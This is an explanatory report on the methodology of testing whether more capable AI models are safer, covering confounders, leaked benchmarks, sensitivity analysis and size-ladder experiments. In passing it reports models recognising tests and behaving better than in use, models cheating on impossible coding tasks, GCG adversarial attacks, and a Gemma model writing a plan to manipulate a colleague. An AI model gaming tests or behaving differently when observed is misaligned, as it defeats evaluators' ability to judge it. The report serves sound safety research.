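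Counting incidents in real use can't replace testing, because the count depends on how much people use a model and what they let it do. If two models each cause harm once in every million tasks, and people give one of them ten times as many tasks, it will have about ten times as many incidents. More capable models often get more work and wider permissions. The count also misses incidents that companies don't notice.

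Incidents can also happen during tests. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites notices from OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face about a security incident during a model evaluation in July 2026. Researchers who count incidents have to decide whether to classify such a case as behaviour in use or as a test result.

### When test items leak into training data

Public safety tests can also end up in the training data of later models. Later models tend to be more capable, so leaked test items could make safety scores rise with capability even if behaviour in use stayed the same.

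The effect of leaked test data depends on what leaks. TruthfulQA has correct answers, so a model that has seen them in training can score well from memory. A leaked list of harmful requests can make the test easier to recognise, but it doesn't by itself teach a model to refuse. If people publish other models' refusals alongside the requests, a later model can learn those too.

Test items can leak into training data in several ways. In 2023, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, into a model's training data, and *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) notes that the company therefore dropped the test. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes leaks after release, when users enter test items into a model and the developer later trains on what they wrote. Even a private test can leak this way,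 because evaluators have to send its items to a company's servers to test a closed model.

The problem may be getting worse. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) checked four public base models on 20 benchmarks and found that some could write out complete test questions with their answer options and answers, although none of this text was in the prompt. It proposes an adjusted score that counts every leaked item as wrong. Suppose a model gets 150 of 200 items right, including 40 that leaked:

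- The reported score is 150/200, or 75%.
- The adjusted score is 110/200, or 55%.
- Leaving out the leaked items gives 110/160, or about 69%.

The adjusted score is a lower limit, because the model might have answered some of the leaked items correctly anyway. Leaving the items out is fairer if they were about as hard as the rest. Researchers would need to treat capability and safety tests the same way, since correcting only one could change the correlation between them.

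*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that even after developers delete exact copies of test items from the training data, paraphrases, discussions of the answers and text generated by other models can still point a model to the right response. Outsiders also have trouble checking for leaks because many developers keep their training data secret, as *SDEval* (2025) notes for models that handle images as well as text. Writing new test items for each round of testing avoids most of these problems, but scores from different rounds are comparable only if the items are equally hard.

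## Can statistical adjustment remove the confounds?

Statistical adjustment can remove a confounder that researchers have identified and measured well, as long as neither capability nor the release decision affects it. Few confounds in comparisons of AI models meet all these conditions. Adjusting for a variable that doesn't meet them can leave a false link between capability and safety in place, create a new one or hide a real one.

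### Partial correlation

The simplest tool is the partial correlation, which estimates how closely capability and safety would correlate among models with the same value of a third variable. With *C* for capability, *S* for safety and *D* for release date, it is

$$r_{CS\cdot D}=\frac{r_{CS}-r_{CD}\,r_{SD}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CD}^2)(1-r_{SD}^2)}}$$

Suppose capability correlates with safety at 0.5 and with date at 0.8, and safety correlates with date at 0.6. Date alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 between capability and safety, which is almost all of the original 0.5. Subtracting 0.48 from 0.5 leaves 0.02, and dividing by the denominator of the partial correlation formula raises this to about 0.04.

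The same idea works on ranks. To test whether two safety scores agree beyond what capability explains, Wang and colleagues ranked the models on all three measures. They then used a straight line to predict each safety rank from the capability rank, and calculated rho between the two sets of prediction errors.

### Controls with measurement error

A model's release date is exact, but it is usually a proxy for something less exact, such as how advanced the developer's methods were. Launch schedules also affect the date, which makes it a less reliable measure of those methods. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from what researchers want to measure.

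If the 0.8 and 0.6 above are correlations with the methods themselves, and release date measures the methods with a reliability of 0.7, then the correlations with date are those values multiplied by √0.7, or 0.67 and 0.50. Adjusting for date leaves a correlation of 0.26 between capability and safety instead of 0.04, so almost half of the false link that adjustment should have removed remains.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem using simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, only reduced it to 0.33. In 92% of 10,000 repetitions, the correlation was still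 statistically significant after controlling for the ratings.

More data makes this worse, because the link that remains after adjustment is more likely to be detected in a larger sample. In the release-date example, a panel of 41 independent models would give a significant result a little over a third of the time, and a panel of 200 would do so about 95% of the time.

Researchers can correct for the error if they know the reliability. Each product or square of correlations with the control in the formula has to be divided by it. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend trying a range of values when the reliability is unknown:

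| Assumed reliability of release date | Adjusted correlation between capability and safety |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | +0.26 |
| 0.9 | +0.21 |
| 0.8 | +0.15 |
| 0.7 | +0.04 |
| 0.6 | −0.16 |

The sign depends on the reliability we assume, so these data aren't enough to determine whether the link is positive or negative. Very low reliabilities are impossible, since a value of 0.4 would imply a correlation above 1 between capability and methods.

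Capability scores have the same weakness when researchers use them as a control. Wang and colleagues found that different halves of their MMLU and GPQA questions ranked models almost identically, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.97 after a correction for test length. But this only shows that each exam is internally consistent. The capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. If each benchmark measures general capability plus something specific to that benchmark, a single one has a reliability of about 0.68 as a measure of general capability, and the average of two has a reliability of about 0.81.

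### Fixed effects and mixed effects

Developers differ in ways that are hard to measure, such as company culture. Fixed effects remove these differences without measuring them. The regression gives each developer its own starting level:

$$S_{ij}=\alpha_j+\beta\,C_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *i* is a model, *j* its developer and $\alpha_j$ the developer's level. Estimating $\beta$ this way gives the same answer as subtracting each developer's average from both scores and fitting one line to all the differences. In the earlier example, where stronger models were always less safe within each of the three developers, the slope changes from +0.80 to −1.

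This method assumes that a developer's influence on safety is the same for all its models, an assumption that fails if the company triples its safety staff between releases. It also assumes that the slope relating safety to capability is the same at every developer. Wang and colleagues' within-family correlations ranged from −0.40 to +0.80 on the jailbreak test, so a single slope might not fit any of the families.

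Fixed effects also discard every comparison between developers, so a developer with only one model contributes nothing to the estimate. The remaining variation can be mostly noise. Suppose a capability score has a reliability of 0.95, and 90% of its variation lies between developers. Measurement error is only 5% of the total variation, but it makes up about half of the 10% that lies within developers. The estimated effect of capability would then be about half its true size.

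A mixed-effects model, the kind of regression in the hospital-robot study, adds the assumption that a developer's level is unrelated to the capability of its models. That is a strong assumption here, since rich developers may do better on both. In effect, the model subtracts only a share of each developer's average:

$$1-\sqrt{\frac{1-\text{ICC}}{1+(m-1)\,\text{ICC}}}$$

The number of models per developer is *m*. ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of variance that lies between developers, measured here on the safety scores after accounting for capability. In the example with three developers, the slope depends heavily on it:

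| Method | Share of developer average subtracted | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed effects, ICC = 0 | 0% | +0.80 |
| Mixed effects, ICC = 0.5 | 50% | +0.38 |
| Mixed effects, ICC = 0.9 | 81% | −0.51 |
| Fixed effects | 100% | −1 |

If the ICC is zero, the mixed model is an ordinary pooled regression. For example, Nakao and Takemoto estimated the variance between their four model families at zero, so the random effects removed no family differences from their results. Adding each developer's average capability as a separate variable avoids the strong assumption. The regression then estimates one slope between developers (+1 in the example) and another within them (−1).

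Neither method removes release date as a confound, because newer models from the same developer are usually more capable. Researchers also have to control for date, which further reduces the little variation that remains.

### Counting models from the same developer

The methods so far change the size of a correlation. Related models also make it less certain. The standard measure of the loss is the design effect:

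$$1+(m-1)\times\text{ICC}$$

Forty models from 12 developers average 3.33 models per developer (*m*). With an ICC of 0.5, roughly what Wang and colleagues' estimates of 0.34 and 0.57 suggest, the design effect is 2.17, so the 40 models provide about as much information as 18 independent ones.

This formula is exact for an average, such as the panel's mean safety score. For a correlation, it is cautious because it assumes that all of a developer's models are equally capable. If capability also varies within developers, the product of the two scores' ICCs replaces the ICC in the formula, as in the earlier formula for related models. If both ICCs are 0.5, the 40 models are equivalent to about 25 independent ones.

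The effective sample size shrinks further when some developers contribute more models than others. In Wang and colleagues' expanded panel, 12 developers contributed between one and eight models each, so in the cautious case the 41 models are equivalent to about 15 independent ones. With an even split, they would be equivalent to about 19.

A developer bootstrap accounts for this without a formula by resampling whole developers instead of single models. Wang and colleagues found that AgentHarm scores tracked jailbreak resistance more closely than avoidance of blackmail and leaking. The range for the difference excluded zero when they resampled models, but touched zero when they resampled the eight developers. This method can still be overconfident with so few developers, since each draw leaves out about a third of them on average.

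The loss also affects what a panel can detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, the smallest detectable correlation among *n* independent models is approximately

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{2.8}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

The smallest detectable correlation is 0.43 with 40 independent models and 0.62 with 18, which matches the figure Wang and colleagues report for their 18-model panel. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 takes about 85 independent models. In the cautious case, where the ICC is 0.5, testing more models from the same 12 developers can't reach that number, because the panel is never equivalent to more than 12/0.5 = 24 independent models. Extra models from the same developers mainly help comparisons within developers.

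### When adjustment does harm

Controlling for every available variable can increase bias. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) goes through 17 small causal diagrams, and in some of them the control that increases bias is measured before the supposed cause takes effect. The right choice of controls depends on which variables affect which, and the data alone usually can't settle that.

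Suppose capability affects safety only because developers do more safety work on stronger models. If capability correlates with safety work at 0.7, and safety work with safety at 0.6, then capability and safety correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Controlling for safety work reduces this correlation to 0, even though capability does affect safety. If a developer's budget also pays for both capability and safety work, the budget is the better control because it comes before both.

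Controlling for a proxy for safety work can also create a spurious correlation. Suppose system cards are longer when the model is more capable, because there is more to test, and when the developer cares more about safety. Suppose also that developers who care more make safer models, but that capability has no effect on safety. If capability and the developer's concern each correlate with card length at 0.6, and concern correlates with safety at 0.6, then controlling for card length produces a correlation of −0.29 between capability and safety. This happens because, among models with equally long cards, the less capable ones tend to come from developers who care more about safety.

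Controlling for anything the release process decides can create a false correlation between capability and safety. One example is the delay between the end of training and release. Suppose stronger models wait longer because they need more tests, and models with poor safety results wait longer for repairs. If delay correlates with capability at +0.5 and with safety at −0.5, controlling for it changes the correlation between capability and safety from a true value of zero to +0.33. Delay is a collider, meaning that both capability and safety affect it, so a strong model with a short delay probably had good safety results.

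Release date can have the same flaw, since it includes the delay. The date when training ended is a better control if the developer publishes it. No control can correct for selection that happened before the panel existed, because a regression on public models has no data on models that developers held back.

Controlling for a variable that affects safety only through capability can make confounding worse. Suppose training computation is such a variable, and an unmeasured feature of the training recipe affects both capability and safety. If that feature has a correlation of 0.5 with each, it creates a false correlation of 0.25 between them. If computation has a correlation of 0.7 with capability, controlling for computation raises the false correlation to 0.35, because it removes some of the variation in capability that doesn't come from the recipe while leaving all the variation that does.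 Cinelli and colleagues call this bias amplification.

Some researchers adjust for capability by subtracting from each safety score the part that capability predicts. This helps when comparing developers or comparing two safety tests. But the adjustment removes any correlation between the scores and capability, so the adjusted scores can't show whether capability affects safety.

Controlling for a step on the path from capability to the safety score makes sense if the step changes the score but not the model's actual safety. Test recognition is such a step when it makes a model behave well in tests but not in use. It is hard to measure, though, because models often recognise a test without saying so.

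### When date and capability are too closely tied

Even a proper control can leave too little to analyse. If date is the only control and correlates with capability at *r*, it multiplies the variance of the estimated slope by

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

When a regression controls for release date, the correlation *r* between capability and date multiplies the variance of the estimated effect of capability on safety by 1/(1 − *r*²), the variance inflation factor. The factor is 2.8 at *r* = 0.8 and about 10 at 0.95, where 41 models would give about as precise an estimate as four models whose capability was unrelated to their age. The estimate would then depend on the few exceptions, such as small models that came out late. Controlling for date also lowers the variance somewhat if date explains part of the differences in safety. Dropping date from the regression would make the estimate look precise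 but bring the confounding back.

### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Researchers can't adjust for a confounder they haven't measured, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain the whole result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, illustrate this with a survey from Darfur, Sudan, where people injured in attacks on their villages held more pro-peace attitudes. People in village centres might have been both more likely to be injured and more in favour of peace. If injured people were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to raise the peace score by more than 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 1, to reduce the estimated effect of injury to zero. Someone who knows these villages can judge whether that is plausible.

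Their robustness value summarises this in one number. It is the share of the remaining variation that a confounder would have to explain, in both the supposed cause and the outcome, to reduce the estimate to zero:

$$RV=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right),\qquad f=\frac{|t|}{\sqrt{df}}$$

Any regression table supplies the *t*-value and the degrees of freedom, *df*. The correlation of +0.34 between capability and jailbreak resistance, across 41 models, makes a useful test case. A regression on the ranks has 39 degrees of freedom and a *t*-value of 2.26:

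- *f* is 2.26/√39 = 0.36, and *f*² is 0.13.
- The robustness value is ½(√(0.017 + 0.523) − 0.131) = 0.30.

A confounder would erase the result if it explained 30% of the variation in capability ranks and 30% of the variation in safety ranks that capability leaves unexplained. These shares correspond to correlations of about 0.55. In the worst case, where the confounder explained all the remaining variation in safety ranks, it would need to explain only 12% of the variation in capability ranks. Adding models wouldn't change these figures if the correlation stayed at 0.34, because confounding doesn't shrink as a sample grows.

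Statistical significance is much more fragile. Even if the 41 models were independent, a confounder that explained about 3% of each would make the result non-significant at the 5% level.

By the partial correlation formula, adjusting for a confounder erases the +0.34 if the product of its correlations with capability and safety reaches 0.34. The obvious candidate is release date, which correlated with safety at 0.61 in Nakao and Takemoto's hospital test. If the same held for the jailbreak test, date would only need to correlate with capability at 0.56, which seems quite plausible for a panel that spans several generations of models. With the correlations of 0.8 and 0.6 from the first example, the adjusted correlation would be −0.29. So the +0.34 is weak evidence that capability itself makes models harder to jailbreak.

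The hardest part is judging how strong an unmeasured confounder could be. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that this usually requires judging the size of the bias directly. A common shortcut is to compare the confounder with a measured variable, for instance by arguing that no hidden factor could matter more than release date. Cinelli and Hazlett show that informal versions of this comparison can mislead, and offer formal bounds instead. *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) adds that earlier methods can give wrong answers when the controls correlate with the missing variable. That is likely here, since a developer's safety spending probably grows over time.

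The number of developers matters too. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) extends the method to causes that apply to whole groups, using group averages. For a company-wide safety policy, the expanded panel would supply 12 developer averages instead of 41 separate models.

Sensitivity analysis also assumes that the rest of the regression is sound. A high robustness value doesn't make an estimate reliable if the regression controls for a collider. The table lists, for each confound, an adjustment that helps and one that can mislead.

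| Confound | Adjustment that helps | Adjustment that misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models have better methods | Control for the date when training ended, and try several reliabilities | Controlling for a release date that depends on test results |
| Developers differ | Fixed effects, or separate slopes within and between developers | A mixed model that estimates no variation between developers from only a few of them |
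| Related models count as separate evidence | Resample whole developers | Treating every model as independent |
| Rich developers do more safety work | Control for the developer's budget | Controlling for safety work that capability triggers |
| The safety test partly measures capability | None; the test has to measure skill and behaviour separately | Subtracting the part of the safety score that capability predicts |
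| Developers choose which models to release | None without scores for unreleased models | Controlling for release delay or access limits |
| Models recognise tests | Control for recognition, if researchers can measure it well | Controlling only for written mentions of tests |

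## Which comparisons isolate the effect of capability?

A comparison isolates the effect of capability if the models differ in capability but share everything else that affects safety. The experiments that come closest either train models of several sizes with the same recipe or hold size and computing power fixed and change the safety training. Their results so far suggest that making a model larger doesn't reliably make it harder to attack, and that a small change in training can raise safety scores considerably.

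### Models of different sizes with one recipe

A size ladder is a set of models that one team trains with the same recipe at different sizes. Larger models are usually more capable, so capability varies while the developer, the training text and the date stay the same.

Pythia, which Amin used, is a family of eight models of different sizes built for research. Each model learned from about 300 billion tokens (pieces of words) of public text, in the same order at every size (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023, *Pythia*). The team trained each size twice, once on the original text and once on a version without near-duplicate passages, and saved 154 snapshots of each model during training. These are base models without safety training, so differences in safety training can't confound comparisons between sizes.

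A ladder removes differences between developers and dates, but it can't show which of the many things that change with size caused a result.

### Are larger models harder to attack?

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) tested whether size makes a model harder to fool, using ten Pythia models, some smaller than the original eight. They trained each model on six classification tasks, such as telling spam from ordinary email or judging which of two chatbot replies is less harmful. They then attacked the models, mainly with GCG, which searches for a short string of tokens that makes the model change its answer.

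A weak model gets many answers wrong even without an attack, which could look like poor robustness. The team therefore counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly beforehand. This mostly separates robustness from skill, although a weak model may get only the easier items right.

Before any safety training, size helped on some tasks and not on others:

- On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time.
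- On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.
- On a task that asks which of two words is longer, size made no difference.

Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, tested from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, gave similarly mixed results, with smaller differences between sizes. A researcher who used only the film reviews would have concluded that larger models are much more robust.

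Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, which trains models on attacked examples with the correct answers. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of 1,000 attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. More rounds reduced it to below 5% for models of every size.

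Larger models needed fewer rounds of safety training than smaller ones to reach the same robustness, but more computing power. So the effect of size depends on what counts as equal safety training. The larger model ends up safer if every model gets the same number of examples, but the smaller one does if every model gets the same amount of computing power.

A developer that used one set of safety examples for all its models could produce a positive correlation between capability and safety. Part of that correlation would be a real effect of capability if larger models learn more from each example. But the larger Pythia models mostly kept their initial advantage during training rather than extending it, so some of their efficiency came from starting ahead.

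Size also affected how well the training carried over to new attacks. When the team moved the attack string from the end of the text to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness, while some smaller ones stopped improving. No model reliably resisted a string at the beginning.

### Families of released models

Released chat models are a less controlled comparison because they have already had safety training. Howe and colleagues found that the Qwen2.5 chat models became steadily harder to attack as they got larger. They suggest that safety training works better on larger models, which their own adversarial training makes plausible. But Alibaba did the chat models' safety training, and outsiders can't check whether each size had the same amount. Before any attack, the smallest model refused 55.6% of the harmful requests and the largest refused 98.1%.

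Other families don't agree on the direction. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports how often Google's Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers:

| Gemma 3 size | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 6.2% |
| 4 billion | 8.6% |
| 12 billion | 15.6% |
| 27 billion | 14.5% |

The larger models tended to add an ethical warning and then help anyway. In one published example, the 27-billion-parameter model wrote a step-by-step plan for manipulating a colleague. The 1-billion-parameter model clearly refused, so its safety in this case wasn't just an inability to answer.

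*SafeRBench* (2025), by contrast, found that larger models in the DeepSeek and Qwen3 series were safer. It adds that further scaling can reduce this gain because the models become too helpful.

The rank correlation (rho) between size and safety is −0.8 across the four Gemma models, but if size and safety were unrelated, four models would still show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, a third of the time. Google could also have used different data or safety examples at each size.

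### Do larger models fail more randomly?

Capability might also change the way models fail. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI models fail consistently, as they would if they pursued the wrong goal, or unpredictably. They usually gave a model each question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

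Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Incoherence is variance divided by error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and close to 1 if its errors are almost all random.

In this invented example, the correct answer to a multiple-choice question is A, and each model chooses B whenever it is wrong. Each answer is written as a list with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and the error is the average squared distance from the correct list.

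| Model | Correct answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Medium | 20% | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.60 | 0.2 |
| Strong | 60% | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

The strong model has the lowest error and the highest incoherence. In this simple case, incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so it rises as a model starts to get a hard question right sometimes. Higher incoherence therefore doesn't mean worse behaviour. Hägele and colleagues mainly used a different formula, based on the probabilities a model assigns to the options, but they report similar patterns with the squared distance.

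Their comparison within one family used Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on MMLU. They grouped the questions by how long the 32-billion model reasoned about them, as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group, but the errors that remained differed:

- On easy questions, errors became more consistent with size.
- On the hardest questions, they became more random, though this trend was noisy. Bias fell with size about as fast as it did on easy questions, but variance fell much more slowly.

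The grouping might exaggerate the second trend, because it selects hard questions partly by how long the largest model reasoned about them. The other sizes also tended to reason longer about the same questions, which makes this less of a concern. Another limit is that the Qwen3 models, though they share an architecture, may not have had the same training data.

The results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini concern the length of reasoning, not capability. Each model's errors were more random on questions that it reasoned about for longer. Across repeated attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were about as accurate but less consistent. The models come from two companies with different training recipes, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of capability.

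In a third experiment, the team trained its own models at several sizes to imitate a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models got closer to the target, but their bias fell faster than their variance, so a larger share of the remaining error was random. This is the cleanest of the three comparisons because the team controlled the training recipe, but performance on a toy task is weak evidence about how a large chatbot misbehaves.

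Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as "inconsistent". Their method needs a known correct answer or goal, so it can't measure hidden objectives. The experiments show that size can change the kind of errors a model makes, but not whether larger models are safer.

### Changing the safety training at equal computing cost

The reverse design keeps computing power fixed and changes what the model learns. Biderman and colleagues did this on a small scale by repeating the last 7% or 21% of Pythia's training with most masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. The change reduced gender bias on a targeted benchmark.

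OpenAI ran a much larger experiment of this type. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, compares two models that started from the same point and used the same amount of computing power for reinforcement learning. One trained only on standard data. For the other, the team replaced 5% of the data with realistic conversations it had written to test fifteen traits, such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and rewarded answers that showed those traits. The conversations covered twelve fields, including health, law and engineering.

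The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 alignment, safety and health tests it was not trained on, by 9.1 percentage points on average. After a correction for running many tests, 30 of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

Two further runs help to show what caused the gains. In the first, the model trained on the same conversations but was rewarded for general helpfulness. It didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, so the conversations alone weren't enough. In the second, the new training covered only health, but the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests outside health, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

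More frequent refusals explain some of the improvement. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. The team therefore also compared only the cases where neither model refused, and the new model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.11 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

However, seven of those 20 tests measure the trained traits directly, and the average gain on the other 13 was 0.06. The gain was close to zero on the tests for scheming and for deception in written reasoning, so refusals may account for most of the progress there.

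Recognising that it was being tested could also have helped the trait-trained model. On 16 tests built from real user data, which a model should find harder to recognise as tests, it won 14, but by only 3.6 points on average.

### Did capability stay equal?

Capability did not stay equal in OpenAI's experiment. The model with trait training also scored higher on every capability and instruction-following test in the comparison:

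| Test | Standard training | With trait training | Difference (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, science questions | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| HMMT, competition maths | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

Jagadeesh and colleagues present these figures as evidence that alignment training doesn't reduce capability, and the figures support that claim well. But the experiment doesn't show that safety improved while capability stayed the same, because some of the safety gain could have come from better reasoning.

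The known difference between these two models is a change in 5% of the training data, which seems to have raised both their capability and safety scores. This is direct evidence that a training recipe can act as a confounder, since someone who plotted just these two models could conclude that capability makes models safer.

The published margins of error cover variation among test questions but not between training runs. Chang and colleagues found that models trained with identical recipes can differ noticeably in how often jailbreaks succeed against them, so repeating both training runs with several seeds would make the result more convincing.

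In a later test, the team trained models to give bad medical advice, and the one with trait training kept more of its good behaviour. But the comparison model hadn't had any of the reinforcement learning, so the team acknowledges that the difference could come from reinforcement learning in general rather than the trait training specifically.

### An experiment with 36 models

To separate the effect of size from that of safety training, an experiment has to vary both independently. A reasonable version would use four sizes, three amounts of safety training and three random seeds, which makes 36 models:

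- **Sizes:** 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, all trained on the same text.
- **Safety training:** none, a standard amount and three times that amount, drawn from one pool of examples.
- **Seeds:** three separate pretraining runs at each size.
- **Tests:** a fixed list, with the judge and the treatment of unclear answers chosen before training starts.
- **Reporting:** every score of every model, including models that turn out badly.

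Suppose the safety scores, averaged over the three seeds, were as follows:

| Size | No safety training | Standard amount | Triple amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 60 | 75 |
| 4 billion | 36 | 57 | 73 |
| 16 billion | 32 | 54 | 71 |
| 64 billion | 28 | 51 | 69 |

In each column, larger models are less safe. Suppose a company gives the smallest model no safety training, the middle two the standard amount and the largest triple the standard amount. Its public models would score 40, 57, 54 and 69, and rho between size and safety would be +0.8. Only the full table shows that size made the models less safe and that safety training more than offset this.

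The table also shows an interaction. Each step up in size costs 4 points without safety training but only 2 with the triple amount. Researchers could estimate all of this with one regression:

$$S=\mu+\beta\,\text{size}+\gamma\,\text{training}+\delta\,(\text{size}\times\text{training})+u_{\text{run}}+\varepsilon$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of size without safety training, $\gamma$ is the effect of safety training, and $\delta$ shows whether that training works better on larger models. The term $u_{\text{run}}$ allows for differences between pretraining runs.

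The experiment needs only 12 pretraining runs, because the team can copy each pretrained model and give each copy a different amount of safety training. This saves a lot of computing power, but copies of the same model aren't independent. The experiment therefore measures the effect of safety training more precisely than the effect of size, since there are only three pretraining runs at each size.

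If the average scores of runs at the same model size have a standard deviation of 5 points, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points between the smallest and largest models. Six seeds would lower the detectable difference to about 8 points. A null result would therefore rule out only a fairly large effect of size.

The team should also run several safety tests, because Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average pairwise correlation of only 0.107 among 33 alignment tests across 13 OpenAI models.

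Size is also only a proxy for capability, so the team needs to run the capability tests on all 36 models too. The results would show whether safety training raises capability scores, as it did in OpenAI's experiment. The team can also use snapshots, because a large model partway through training may score the same on capability as a smaller model at the end. If their safety scores differ, something other than capability is affecting behaviour.

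### Would the answer hold for leading models?

Results from small models might not predict the behavior of much larger ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) gives some evidence that they can predict something narrower, the error of safety probes, which are simple classifiers that monitor a model by reading its internal activity. The study trained probes on 20 base models from five families and fitted formulas for how probe error falls with model size. Formulas based on a family's smallest models predicted the probe error of the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases.

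That prediction is for the next model size up, and it concerns a monitoring tool rather than the model's own behaviour. The model's behaviour may be harder to predict, since small models can be too weak to complete the agent tasks in which larger ones misbehave. Longer reasoning or more reinforcement learning can also increase capability, and these may affect safety differently from size.

The same training recipe may also suit some model sizes better than others. Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model with an architecture that other researchers advise against below 6 billion parameters, and they used far larger batches than usual for the smallest models. The Pythia models still performed about as well as Meta's OPT models of the same size, so these choices don't seem to have reduced capability much. Training every model on the same amount of text also meant that the largest had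 about 25 tokens per parameter, while the smallest had about 4,300.

Even Pythia's training recipe isn't identical at every size. The learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each training step, is about eight times higher for the smallest model than for the largest. Some adjustment of this kind is probably unavoidable. A team could make the adjustment fair by tuning each size only on capability tests and fixing the settings before running any safety tests, so that the safety results can't influence the recipe.
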